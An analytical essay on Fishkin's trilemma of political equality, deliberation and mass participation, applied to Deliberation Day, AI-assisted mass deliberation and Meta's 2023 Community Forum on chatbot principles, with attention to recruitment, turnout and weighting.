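# The trilemma of political equality, deliberation and mass participation in public input on AI

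## The argument that a democratic design can have only two of three values

James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, describes a "trilemma of democratic reform" that applies to consulting the public. It involves three things a democrat might want: political equality, where everyone's views count equally; deliberation, where people think a question through with others before answering it; and mass participation, where most of the population takes part. In *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics* (2020), Fishkin argues that anyone who uses familiar democratic practices to secure two of these can expect to fail at the third.

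Fishkin had elections, referendums and policy consultations in mind. Companies and public bodies that ask ordinary people how AI systems should behave face the same choice between hearing a few hundred people at length and hearing a great many briefly.

### The three values

Political equality is the degree to which a decision process gives each person's views the same weight. Fishkin's test, in *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical* (2011), is whether the design gives each person a theoretically equal chance of being the decisive voter. Elections to the United States Senate fail this test because a voter in Rhode Island has far more power over the chamber's membership than a voter in New York. A lottery passes if every citizen has the same chance of selection and the organisers count the views of those selected equally, even though most people end up with no say.

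For Fishkin, deliberation means weighing reasons about what should be done, in shared discussion and under good conditions, where participants have reasonably good information and a balanced exchange with others who take part conscientiously. A citizen who studies a policy alone is not deliberating in this sense, and neither is a crowd that argues for hours having heard only one side. The view a person holds after deliberating is a considered judgment, whether or not it has changed.

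Mass participation is harder to define. In 2011 Fishkin defined participation loosely, as action by ordinary citizens meant to influence politics or policy. By 2020 he required action by "the bulk of the population". A national election normally meets this requirement, but the right to sue does not, because few people use it even though everybody has it.

A case from Japan shows what is at stake in mass participation, even when a well-run lottery already represents everybody. In 2011 the Japanese government was considering a switch to individually funded pensions, and ordinary polls put support close to 70 per cent. Organisers then held a Deliberative Poll, Fishkin's own design, in which a random sample answers a survey, spends a weekend or so discussing the issue, and answers the same survey again. Support fell from 69 per cent before the discussions to 29 per cent afterwards. The participants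 had realised that under the plan they would bear the investment risk of their own retirement. According to Fishkin, the government eventually followed the sample's reasoning.

That may well have been the better policy. But the rest of Japan had not spent the weekend on it, and anyone outside the sample who still liked the plan lost out because the participants had changed their minds. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that such arrangements ask citizens to defer blindly to the sample. Fishkin rejects the word "blindly", since organisers can publish the reasons for the shift, but he concedes that representing people's views through a random sample is different from having them take part. He treats mass participation as a proxy for universal consent, and a sample cannot consent on other people's behalf.

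### What each pair leaves out

A referendum combines political equality with mass participation, since each vote counts equally and millions of people vote. Deliberation suffers, for a reason that the economist Anthony Downs set out in 1957 and called rational ignorance. Suppose that a vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of settling the result, and that the better outcome is worth $10,000 to the voter. Learning enough to vote correctly then earns her, on average, a tenth of a cent. An evening of her time is worth more to her than that, so she doesn't read the official handbook and relies on whatever impression she already has. The same calculation applies to a respondent in an opinion poll. On Fishkin's account, referendums and polls do collect the public's consent, but that public is inattentive and campaigners can manipulate it.

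The calculation is weaker than it looks because it assumes that voters care only about their own $10,000. If the same voter values a similar gain to each of a hundred million fellow citizens at a hundredth of her own, the expected return on an informed vote rises to about $1,000, and reading the handbook could be worth an evening. People plainly care about the effects of policy on others, so incentives alone cannot explain why so few of them study it. But Fishkin also cites a large body of survey research which finds that the public in almost every country knows little about politics and pays it little attention. The trilemma depends only on that finding, because mass voting would still be poorly informed even if Downs's account of the cause were incomplete.

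Suppose instead that a town tries to combine deliberation and mass participation by holding open meetings with good briefing papers. Most residents still have little reason to spend an evening on a complex issue, so the people who come are those with a particular interest in it. Their views then count for more than the views of those who stay home, which Fishkin calls participatory distortion. The deliberation also suffers, because some perspectives are missing and others dominate.

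There is decent evidence that the people who choose to take part are unrepresentative. United States regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency must hold public hearings, open to all, before they adopt a major rule. O'Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, cite data confirming that these hearings over-represent people with strong feelings, more education or an organised group behind them. Fishkin describes a similar result from the Obama transition, which invited the public to submit and rank policy ideas online. Participants put legalising marijuana and online gambling at the top, although the country was in two wars and an economic crisis. Because that exercise involved little deliberation, it is evidence of self-selection but does not show whether long, well-run meetings would attract an equally unrepresentative group. The extra time such meetings require is some reason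 to expect a greater skew.

Participatory distortion would disappear if practically everyone took part, because nobody would be left to be under-represented. Equality and participation would then no longer conflict. This part of the trilemma therefore assumes that turnout for anything demanding will fall far short of everyone. Even in ancient Athens, the model of direct democracy, the Assembly's meeting place could hold only about 6,000 of the 30,000 to 60,000 eligible citizens, as Fishkin (2019) notes in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*. That is a tenth to a fifth of the people entitled to attend, who did not include women, slaves or resident foreigners.

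The Athenians also combined deliberation with political equality by filling some bodies by lot. Modern versions, called mini-publics, are small groups of ordinary people, chosen to resemble the population, who deliberate on an issue. In a Deliberative Poll, the organisers pay participants' costs and an honorarium, and give them briefing materials that an advisory committee of opposing interests has checked. They assign participants at random to small groups with trained moderators, and each group puts questions to competing experts. Participants record their final views in a confidential questionnaire and are not pressed to agree. This changes the incentives that Downs described. Each participant has one vote among a few hundred and one voice in a group of about fifteen, so it is worth her while to read the briefing materials.

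Answers to more than two thirds of the opinion questions in Deliberative Polls have changed significantly, according to Fishkin. O'Flynn and Sood suspect that part of the change is an artefact of the survey method, since the first survey usually reaches distracted people by telephone and the last one goes to motivated people with a form in front of them. But this difference in method can't explain a fall as large as 69 to 29 per cent.

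A sample of 500 from a country of 50 million excludes nearly everyone, since each citizen has a 1-in-100,000 chance of taking part. Television can show the event to everyone else, but Fishkin reports only a small effect on viewers' sense of civic engagement and little sign that watching leads people to deliberate themselves.

### Speaking time and sample size

Deliberation favours small groups, though a small group can still represent a large population. If each participant speaks for five minutes while the others listen, twelve people need an hour. A thousand people need 83 hours, or about two working weeks, and a million need nine and a half years, running day and night.

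The accuracy of a random sample behaves quite differently. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for a sample of *n* people is

1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*).

With *n* = 1,000, the margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points. Population size affects it only through a separate correction factor, √((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1)) for a population of *N*, which is very close to 1 unless the sample is a large share of the population. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of 3.08 points in a city of 100,000 and 3.10 points in a country of 100 million.

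| People | Speaking time at five minutes each | Margin of error as a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 hour | about 28 points |
| 300 | 25 hours | 5.7 points |
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 3.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5 years | 0.1 points |

Increasing the number of participants from a thousand to a million multiplies the total speaking time by a thousand but reduces the margin of error by three percentage points. That gain would not justify the extra time for someone who wants only an accurate picture of public opinion, so the case for including a million people has to rest on the value of taking part.

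Organisers can avoid the nine and a half years by running groups at the same time. A million people in groups of twelve would make about 83,000 groups, which could all finish within an hour. But organisers would have to find a moderator for each group, and each person would hear from only eleven others. Any scheme of this kind raises the question of whether the public is deliberating together or holding thousands of separate conversations.

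Even five minutes is fairly generous when an agenda has several items. O'Flynn and Sood describe a group of 20 with five hours to discuss multiple issues. Divided equally, that gives each person fifteen minutes (they say ten) to speak on all of them.

The margin of error also makes a mini-public's results look more reliable than they are. It measures only the chance variation from random selection, so it doesn't account for people who refuse the invitation. It also assumes that respondents are independent of one another, but they no longer are after a weekend of talking in the same small groups. O'Flynn and Sood point out that if the make-up of a group influences its members, the same sample could produce different results if people were randomly assigned to different groups. The true uncertainty about what the whole public would think after deliberating is therefore larger than 3.1 points,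 and the formula cannot show how much larger.

### How strong the claim is

Fishkin has not proved an impossibility, but List (2011), *The Logical Space of Democracy*, does so for a different "democratic trilemma". The philosopher Christian List shows that, for all but the simplest problems, no voting procedure can meet three requirements at once: coping with any mix of opinions, respecting majorities in a minimal sense, and producing consistent collective judgments. The oldest illustration comes from Condorcet. If a third of voters rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that better technology or more civic spirit cannot remove.

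Fishkin's claim has no such backing, and he doesn't say it does. It concerns "familiar democratic practices" and holds under "most foreseeable practical conditions". The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has argued that the mass public engaged seriously with constitutional questions at a few points in American history, including the Founding, Reconstruction and the New Deal. Fishkin is willing to grant these exceptions, but he replies that nobody designed those episodes or can schedule another.

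A small sample leaves out most people by definition, but the trilemma's other two failures depend on how people behave when informing themselves takes effort and seems to make no difference. Payment, a public holiday, or software that made good discussion easy could change that behavior. Fishkin's own solution, Deliberation Day, is a plan for everyone to deliberate that aims to change these conditions. A single design that got most of a population to deliberate on equal terms would show that the trilemma can be overcome.

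Such a design would not clearly refute Fishkin, who could reply that his claim covers only familiar practices. The values are also matters of degree. In his 2020 article he refers to the bulk of the population without giving a figure, and he sets no minimum for deliberation either. The trilemma is most useful for placing the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a process achieves all three values. They should be able to explain which of the usual obstacles it removed, and how.

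### The wording from 1991 to the present

The list of values in the trilemma has changed, though later authors tend to cite it as if it were fixed. Fishkin's early version seems to have had a different third value. According to the blog post *Deliberative Democracy* (2011), a thin source, a text of his from 1991 describes a tension between deliberation, political equality and non-tyranny. Non-tyranny means avoiding decisions that impose severe losses on some people when an alternative would have imposed such losses on nobody.

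His 1991 book, *Democracy and Deliberation*, proposed a national jury of randomly selected party members who would question the candidates early in the primary season and then vote. Reviewing the book, the law professor Michael Fitts (1993, *Book Review*) liked the idea for primaries but worried about extending it. He wrote that giving only a representative sample a meaningful way to participate might worsen the decline in participation by everyone else. In the trilemma, this concern now appears as the value of mass participation.

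In Fishkin (2009), *When the people speak*, "the trilemma of democratic reform" had become a chapter title, and the three values were political equality, deliberation and participation. Fishkin held that a commitment to any two would routinely undermine the third. The 2011 article kept non-tyranny as a fourth principle and sorted democratic theories by which two they embrace. Competitive democracy, meaning rule through contested elections, embraces political equality and non-tyranny; elite deliberation, deliberation and non-tyranny; participatory democracy, participation and political equality; and deliberative democracy, political equality and deliberation. None of the four theories pairs deliberation with mass participation. He wrote in the article that theories aspiring to more than two principles are "utopian or vacuous" because they hide hard choices.

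*Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2018) presents the trilemma as a challenge that new institutions can overcome. This contrasts sharply with "utopian or vacuous", but Fishkin was putting more weight on an existing idea, Deliberation Day, rather than adopting a new view. He and Ackerman had published the plan for it in 2004, and the 2011 article mentions it as an ambitious experiment that would satisfy deliberative democracy in principle.

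Some recent writers on AI call the third value "inclusion". *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) credits the trilemma to Fishkin's work of 1991 and 2011 and lists its values as political equality, deliberation and inclusion. It defines inclusion as having as many people as possible exercise their voice or their right to vote, which is close to what Fishkin means. But "inclusion" has a second meaning that "mass participation" does not. Designers of mini-publics often call them inclusive because everyone had an equal chance of selection, and Fishkin allows that one could argue this. In that sense, a panel of 200 can be inclusive in a country of millions.

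### Three questions for any consultation

The trilemma turns into a practical test once each value becomes something an outsider can check.

Judging political equality requires finding out how the organisers recruited people and who is missing as a result. Inviting people at random is not enough. *Deliberative Democracy and Constitutions* (Fishkin, 2010) traces the recruitment of the citizens' assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia. The organisers wrote to a random sample of 23,034 people, and 1,715 expressed interest. Of these, 964 came to a selection meeting, where a lottery produced 158 members. The lottery was fair, but it drew only from people who had volunteered for almost a year of work, and nobody collected the data needed to compare them with the 93 per cent of those invited who had not.

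Fishkin says that Deliberative Polls avoid this problem, because their organisers survey people before inviting them and can check who dropped out. The survey can show how those who attend differ from those who don't, but it does not remove the difference. O'Flynn and Sood found that, on average, roughly three quarters of invitees to 14 Deliberative Polls did not attend. Attendance ranged from 92 per cent in a Chinese locality to 4.1 per cent in Argentina, and was 12 per cent in Greece. Those who came typically knew more about politics than those who stayed away. Some groups were never invited, since a sample drawn by telephone will usually miss prisoners, hospital patients and the homeless.

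Judging how deliberative a process was requires knowing how much time participants had, what information they saw, and whether they had to answer one another's reasons, not just whether discussion was scheduled. Studies of Deliberative Polls suggest that about two thirds of participants' learning of public facts, including those in the briefing materials, happens before the small groups meet, so a process without such materials starts at a disadvantage. In the online polls studied, many participants hardly spoke in their groups, and the better informed spoke far more than the others. People with an equal chance of being selected can therefore have very unequal influence on the discussion.

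Mass participation is measured by dividing the number of people who took part by the number whom the decision affects. The first number is easy to report and can sound impressive by itself, but deciding whom to count in the second takes some argument. A Deliberative Poll on schools in Northern Ireland admitted only parents of school-age children, and O'Flynn and Sood ask why it should have left out future parents, or the taxpayers who fund the schools. With AI, the affected population is often far larger and has no register to count from. Collective Constitutional AI, in which about a thousand people voted on rules for a chatbot, had far more participants than most citizens' assemblies do, but they were a very small share of the people who might use such a chatbot or be affected by others' use of it.

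## Deliberation Day, a plan for everyone to deliberate

Deliberation Day is a proposed national holiday, two weeks before a major election, on which voters would meet near their homes to discuss their choice. Ackerman and Fishkin designed it for the United States in *Deliberation Day* (2004). They modelled it on the Deliberative Poll but would open it to every registered voter. Each participant would receive $150 for the day. The holiday would last two days, with everyone entitled to take one of them off, so that the rest of the economy could keep running.

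Ackerman and Fishkin compare their plan to the secret ballot. For much of the nineteenth century, Americans voted in plain view of party bosses, who rewarded the loyal and punished the independent. Curtained voting booths ended this without making anyone more virtuous. In their view, public ignorance about politics is also largely caused by how the country organises its elections, though they admit that this problem has no equally simple fix.

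### How the day would run

In the plan described by the Participedia entry *Deliberation Day* (2010), preparations start a month ahead, when debate organisers ask each candidate to name the one or two issues that matter most to the nation. This gives two to four themes. On the day, people go to a local school or community centre and join randomly assigned groups of 15. Each group watches a televised debate between the candidates, then spends an hour working out which questions it left unanswered. Members vote on the questions they most want to ask. A foreman, like that of a jury, moderates the discussion.

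About 33 of these groups then meet as an assembly of 500, where a nonpartisan moderator puts the top-ranked questions to local representatives of the parties. After lunch the small groups decide whether they got proper answers, and either write new questions or revive ones the assembly had no time for. A second assembly begins at 3:00. At 4:15 participants start discussing what they have heard. The foreman signs their certificates at 5:00, and there is no vote until the election.

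The plan differs from the Deliberative Poll in several ways, mostly because of its size. Fifty million people would make 3.3 million groups of 15, far too many for each to have a trained moderator. The event lasts a day instead of a weekend, and an hour of discussion among 15 people leaves four minutes each. Party representatives answer the questions, although Fishkin's 2020 article also includes competing experts. If each question and its answers take five minutes, an hour-long assembly can cover twelve questions, so most groups will not hear their own question answered. Ackerman and Fishkin compare the two formats in their book and conclude that the differences don't seriously weaken the lessons of the polls.

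That conclusion looks optimistic, particularly because random assignment at a neighbourhood school can only mix neighbours, while a national Deliberative Poll mixes people from all over a country. In a district where 85 per cent of people favour the same party, a group of 15 would contain about two dissenters on average, and roughly one group in eleven would contain none. Participedia's list of standard objections to the plan includes group polarisation, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described as the tendency of like-minded people to talk one another into a stronger version of what they already believed. Fishkin has found that opinions in Deliberative Polls do not necessarily polarise, but those polls used mixed groups with trained moderators.

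A reviewer in The New York Review of Books accepted that national deliberation would improve voters' understanding, but was more worried that politicians might do their best to corrupt the discussions, since the holiday would be part of the election process and Deliberative Polls had not been. The reviewer cited California's system of initiative and recall, which progressives created to give voters power over politicians and the rich, but which those same interests later captured.

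### What it would cost, and who would come

In 2004, Ackerman and Fishkin wrote for the Center for American Progress, a think tank, that Deliberation Day would cost under $2 billion to operate for 50 million people, including free lunches and school buses to 90,000 sites. According to Participedia, the totals in their book are over $1.5 billion for 50 million participants and over $2 billion for 70 million.

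None of these figures can include the stipends, because paying 50 million people $150 each would cost $7.5 billion. The full cost would be around $9 billion, about four fifths of it stipends. Ackerman and Fishkin call the plan affordable "in terms of real economic resources". That measure could arguably exclude the stipends, since a payment from taxpayers to participants uses up no labour or materials, but the government would still have to find the money. Fishkin has since suggested holding the discussions online, with software as the moderator, to cut the cost greatly. That would save on halls, buses and lunches, but not on stipends unless people were willing to take part for less.

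"There is no need for a massive turnout", Ackerman and Fishkin wrote for the Center for American Progress. About 105 million Americans had voted in 2000, and they argued that if only a third as many came, millions of votes might shift in a day, which no serious politician could ignore. Candidates would have to prepare longer and more substantial arguments, so even people who had stayed at home would hear better campaigns.

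This is a sensible argument about campaigning, and it holds even if most people don't take part. But only about half of American adults voted in 2000, so a third of that year's voters is about a sixth of adults. Even the 70 million people in the larger costing would be only about a third of adults. Both figures fall well short of the "bulk of the population" that Fishkin later required.

Nobody knows how many people would take part. In October 2004 a production company organised a "PBS Deliberation Day" in 17 American cities, but it used randomly selected groups, so it could not show how many people would come if everyone could. *Reviving Democratic Citizenship?* (Ackerman, 2013) still proposed the holiday, and Fishkin acknowledged in 2020 that it had yet to happen.

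### Lafont's objection to deciding by sample

In his exchange with Cristina Lafont, Fishkin uses the holiday to answer her main objection to mini-publics. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?*, argued that giving mini-publics the power to decide would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. This is because, as she explains in her 2019 book, *Democracy without Shortcuts*, everyone who did not take part would have to practise "blind deference".

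Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, says that a person defers blindly when she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made herself, had she thought about it with the relevant information. A voter who tosses a coin to pick a candidate defers blindly, but one who picks a candidate because they share her values does not, even if she knows nothing about the issues. Deferring to experts can also be blind, because a person could be sure that a panel will reach the correct answer and still have no idea whether she could accept that answer as her own.

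Lafont argues that unless a mini-public is unanimous, outsiders have no more reason to think its majority shares their values than to think its minority does. She also worries that a panel's advice before a vote could confront opponents with an apparent consensus that voters did not reach through their own reasoning. For example, 65 per cent of voters might back a proposal on their own judgment, and passive voters who copy the panel might raise this to 80.

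Lafont's claim about majorities is too strong. In the Japanese pension poll, support for individually funded pensions fell from 69 to 29 per cent. A citizen who doesn't know what she would have concluded that weekend should think she would more likely have joined the 71 per cent who did not support the plan than the 29 per cent who did. Even someone who favoured the plan at the start has some evidence that she would have changed her mind, because at least 40 of every 69 initial supporters in the sample must have done so. Lafont also grants that deferring to a majority is not blind if a person does it because majority rule will most often get her what she wants. The same reasoning applies to the majority of a representative sample.

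The remaining objection is still serious. It applies to anyone with good reason to think their values are unusual, and to almost everyone when a panel splits 52 to 48.

Fishkin replies that deference need not be blind if organisers publish the sample's reasons. But citizens who read and weigh those reasons are making up their own minds, which Lafont has no objection to, and citizens who don't read them are still deferring blindly. His stronger reply is that the alternative, ordinary opinion polling, also relies on random samples that leave out nearly everybody. The Japanese government had two majorities to consider, one that favoured the funded plan before deliberation and one that, after a weekend on the question, had become more willing to pay a higher consumption tax to support the existing system. Fishkin compares this to a jury that votes both before and after the trial, where nobody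 would convict on the first vote.

The jury comparison shows which of two polls a government should listen to, but it is less useful for showing that a government should have to obey either. A jury's verdict is binding because the law gives it that authority, usually over a question of fact about one defendant, while pension reform depends partly on how much risk people want to bear in old age. So Fishkin has a good case for mini-publics as advisers, but Lafont's objection still holds against giving them the final decision.

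Fishkin and Lafont are closer in practice than their exchange suggests. Vrydagh (2020) notes in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a round-up of the debate about the book, that most mini-publics are consultative and that policymakers can cherry-pick their recommendations. Fishkin would say a sample has some power when elected authorities adopt its advice, as Mongolia did with some constitutional changes. Lafont wants mini-publics to stimulate public debate, but Bächtiger and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence* that partisan media and polarised societies mute that effect, so a mini-public with no formal power may achieve very little.

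### Whether a right to take part is enough

To give citizens control, Lafont relies heavily on the right to challenge a law in court, which any affected person can use to force a question back into public debate. Fishkin replies that hardly anyone sues. The share of the population that brings such cases may be as small as the share that sits in mini-publics, and everyone else has to live with the result. He adds that Lafont's main success story, same-sex marriage, is a favourable example, since the same Supreme Court struck down key provisions of the Voting Rights Act.

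The countercharge is valid, because litigation is not mass participation and the judges do the deliberating. But a weakness in Lafont's remedy is no defence of the mini-publics she criticises. The two kinds of exclusion also differ. Someone with a grievance can, at least in principle, start or join a lawsuit, but she can't get herself into a random sample.

Fishkin's point also counts against Deliberation Day. He writes that if everyone has an invitation, anyone who misses it does so "by their own choice", apart from people who are ill or need childcare, for whom he wants special help. But Lafont can say much the same about people who never go to court. Since Fishkin judges her proposal by how many people act, he should judge his own the same way.

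Suppose, then, that some people stay away. Let *t* be the share of the electorate that comes, *a* the share of attenders who hold some view at the end of the day, and *b* the share of absentees who would have held it had they come. The attenders then differ from what the whole electorate would have thought by

(1 − *t*) × (*a* − *b*).

If attenders and absentees differ by 12 points and a third of the electorate attends, the result will be 8 points off, however many millions of people that third contains. Turnout would have to reach about 74 per cent to reduce the error to 3.1 points, the usual margin of error for a perfect random sample of a thousand people. Fishkin accepts the principle, saying that an event with unrepresentative participants loses its claim to show what the whole public would think.

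People who did not attend could still vote two weeks later, and their votes would count equally. But only attendees would write the questions, and candidates would try harder to please them. The 2004 article for the Center for American Progress also predicted that the news would be full of exit polls showing how far the discussions had changed people's minds. If turnout were low, those polls would widely publicize the views of an unrepresentative group just before the election.

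The stipend is a reasonable attempt to prevent this, and it might work better on people with low incomes, who are often missing from civic meetings. The $150 pays people to attend but gives them little new reason to study, because each participant, unlike a member of a small sample, has only one vote among a hundred million. Compulsory attendance would solve the turnout problem, but it would also strengthen a worry that Ackerman and Fishkin raise themselves, that the holiday could turn into compulsory political education.

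Deliberation Day could satisfy political equality, deliberation and mass participation if nearly everyone came and took it seriously. Fishkin says that only a lack of "collective political will" stands in the way. That may be true of passing the law, but he has no trial to show whether people would turn up.

### Landemore's designs for mass deliberation with AI

France came closer to testing mass deliberation in 2019, though without a special holiday. After the Yellow Vest protests over a fuel tax, President Macron called the Great National Debate, two months of public discussion on themes such as taxation and the environment. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore uses the debate to examine how far deliberation can scale. Roughly 500,000 people went to about 10,000 local meetings, and between 500,000 and 1.5 million contributed online.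 She estimates that about 1.5 per cent of the population of 67 million took part.

Retired people, men and Macron's sympathisers were over-represented at the local meetings. The working-class people from the edges of cities who had started the protests were largely absent. The meetings had no facilitators to share out speaking time, and contributors to the government's website could not reply to one another. The trilemma predicts roughly this result for an open invitation, but the result does not show what a paid day off would have done.

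The debate also included 21 randomly selected assemblies, with about 1,400 members in all, and Landemore builds on these. Critics of mini-publics say that a second panel might reach a different conclusion from the first. In France, 12 of 18 regional assemblies independently called for a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition. Each assembly drew its members from a different region, so this was not an exact repetition, but it is some evidence that results do not depend entirely on who is selected.

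Landemore considers two designs that could involve far more people. One is Mass Online Deliberation, proposed by Cyril Velikanov, a retired Russian engineer. Everyone joins a single virtual space and posts proposals and comments, which an algorithm sorts into clusters to make them easier to navigate. Randomly chosen participants then rate the proposals. Velikanov leaves most of the moderating and editing to volunteers. Landemore would give those jobs to AI, but she has doubts about the result. Only the rating step has been tried, in a Finnish consultation on off-road traffic. In such a large crowd, most people might just scroll, and participants are likely to be unrepresentative because they choose to join. The design allows mass participation, if people join, but sacrifices political equality and much of the deliberation.

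Landemore prefers to multiply the random assemblies. In the full version, all 67 million French people would sit in 134,000 assemblies of 500, and organisers would keep reshuffling the members until everyone had talked to everyone else. She rejects this version as too slow and repetitive. Each round would introduce a person to at most 499 others, so meeting the whole country would take at least 134,000 rounds, or 367 years at one round a day.

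She therefore suggests that it might be enough for 10 to 15 per cent of the population to take part. She reasons that people accept referendums in which only half the electorate votes, that deliberating is harder work than voting, and that random selection keeps even a smaller share representative. Alternatively, the assemblies could continue until they stop producing new arguments, with software tracking when the discussions begin to repeat. She also suggests using AI to translate, check facts and carry promising ideas from one assembly to the next, though she recognises that carrying ideas this way could also spread popular prejudices just as efficiently.

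AI would help organisers, who can't hire hundreds of thousands of facilitators, but it does nothing about the time people have to give, which is scarcer. If 15 per cent of the French participated, the other 85 per cent would still be living with conclusions they had no part in reaching, which is what Lafont objects to. Landemore acknowledges this and writes that the ideal of everyone deliberating with everyone must be given up. Her threshold changes the trilemma by reducing how many people must take part for participation to count as mass participation.

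Deliberation Day would still be a large improvement on a single panel of 150. If one person in eight took part, someone with twenty friends could expect to know two or three participants, and could ask them why they had changed their minds.

### Scale as more than headcount

*Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation* (McKinney and Chwalisz, 2025), written for DemocracyNext, questions whether increasing the number of participants should be the aim at all. It calls adding people to a single process "scaling out" and lists four other ways to grow. Organisers can hold deliberations at a higher level of government, such as the global one ("scaling up"), or hold many more of them, on more issues and in more institutions ("scaling across"). Organisers can also give deliberations more influence over decisions ("scaling deep") or improve the quality of the discussion ("scaling in").

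McKinney and Chwalisz worry that including more people may weaken the deliberation itself. Participants come to trust one another over coffee or on the walk between venues, and they need time to set their own agenda and rules. McKinney and Chwalisz doubt that this would survive in very large processes run by software. They base this on practical experience rather than measurements, and they do not oppose experiments. They also cite 2025 research by Fishkin and colleagues as suggesting that larger processes can lead to more reflective voting at elections, which is the effect Deliberation Day would need.

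Most of their list concerns problems outside the trilemma. For example, it is a serious problem if ministers ignore a mini-public's advice, but fixing that would not include anyone who was left out. Only scaling across offers another route to mass participation, by eventually giving each person a turn. They point to the Basque Country, which had no citizens' assemblies five years earlier and now has them at local and provincial level, some permanent.

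In a country with 50 million adults, each with 50 years of adult life, giving everyone one seat in an assembly would take about 6,700 assemblies of 150 people every year. Many of these could be small local bodies, and the experience might make people better citizens in general. But each assembly would still decide its own question with only 150 people, and each citizen would miss more than 300,000 other assemblies held during her adult life.

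## Meta's Community Forums: recruited samples deliberating on AI chatbots

Meta has run a series of Deliberative Polls, which it calls Community Forums, about its own technology. Each forum brings together a few hundred people per country, recruited to resemble the adult population, and gives them information and time to discuss it. Meta thus pursues political equality and deliberation and gives up mass participation. Fishkin's lab at Stanford guides the forums' design, so they are a fair test of how well his method achieves those two values.

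The best-documented forum took place in October 2023 and asked what principles should guide how AI chatbots deal with their users. It had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The organisers recruited each country's sample separately, so the forum was in effect four deliberations on one agenda.

### How the weekend worked

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. YouGov, a polling firm, began with a baseline survey of about 4,000 adults in each country. Participants then received briefing materials vetted by an advisory committee. The agenda had 38 proposals, each with background and arguments for and against. One proposal would let chatbots draw on a user's past conversations without telling the user, and another would make chatbots as humanlike as possible, provided the user knew.

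On 28 and 29 October, participants met by video in small groups moderated by software. Meta says that groups in its forums have eight to ten members. Towards the end of each discussion, the group agreed on questions for a panel of competing experts, who answered them in a plenary session. Groups and plenaries alternated over the weekend, and participants then answered the survey questions again.

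A control group of another 1,108 people answered both surveys but received no briefing materials and joined no discussions. If opinions change among participants but not in the control group, events in the news are unlikely to be the cause.

The agenda was very full. If the weekend included eight hours of small-group discussion, each proposal would get less than 13 minutes, and each member of a group of nine would have about 84 seconds to speak on it.

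### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Expressed interest | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to deliberate | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Turnout among those invited | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |

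Two thirds of the people YouGov interviewed had no interest in taking part. The organisers set aside 1,502 of the 5,476 who were interested for the control group and invited the rest, of whom 39 per cent came.

Chang and colleagues put participation at 9.4 per cent of everyone interviewed. That figure is a little low because it includes the 1,502 people in the control group, who never had the chance to come. If a third of people are interested and 39 per cent of those turn up, the rate is about 13 per cent. This compares well with the 7 per cent who expressed interest in British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, though a weekend is a much smaller commitment.

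People had also selected themselves before the first interview, because YouGov's panels are made up of people who signed up to answer surveys. An adult who had never joined had no chance of selection, and nobody can calculate the average adult's chance. Meta chose the four countries, all of which have large numbers of its users, so a Facebook user in Indonesia had no chance either. The forum therefore fails the test of political equality if that literally means an equal chance of being selected. The organisers can still claim that the participants resembled the population closely enough to stand in for it, but that claim rests mostly on weighting.

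### What weighting can repair

Weighting makes some people's answers count for more than others' so that the sample matches the population. YouGov used a method called raking, which adjusts the weights until the mix of ages and genders is right, then adjusts them again for education level. The second adjustment disturbs the first, so the software repeats both until the sample meets all the targets. In the United States, YouGov also weighted by race.

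The Brazilian sample, for example, needed heavy weighting. Only 26 participants (7.7 per cent) had no more than a primary education. Weighting raised their share to 21.7 per cent, so each of the 26 counts for nearly three people. That is reasonable if they think like other Brazilians with little schooling. But all 26 had joined an online survey panel and then volunteered to spend a weekend talking about AI, so they may well be unusual.

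Weighting also doesn't change the discussion itself, because counting a person's questionnaire three times doesn't give her more time to speak. If the organisers assigned Brazilians at random to groups of nine, about half the groups would have had nobody with only a primary education. In Spain there were only four such people, so at least nine in ten groups had none. Chang and colleagues report that Spaniards with this level of education were 30 to 40 percentage points less supportive than others of chatbots that give predictable answers, but a percentage based on four people means very little.

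YouGov also did not weight by experience with AI. About 60 per cent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. An invitation to discuss AI may well have attracted people who were already using it. This could matter in the United States, where support for letting people use chatbots in any way they like, including for romantic relationships, was 20 to 30 points higher among users than non-users. If only 30 per cent of American adults had used chatbots, rather than 60 per cent, a 25-point gap would have inflated support for that proposal by 7.5 points.

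Weighting by age, gender and education corrects for who attended only if attendees think like people of the same age, gender and education who didn't attend. So Chang and colleagues claim too much when they write that their results are weighted and "therefore" generalise to the population of each country.

### The comparison with the control group

The organisers could have looked for such differences by comparing the participants' answers with those of the 10,868 people they had interviewed who turned out not to be interested, the kind of check that Fishkin counts as a strength of Deliberative Polls. But Chang and colleagues compare the participants only with the control group, whose members came from the same 5,476 volunteers. A close match therefore shows that participants resembled other volunteers, but it is little evidence that they resembled the public.

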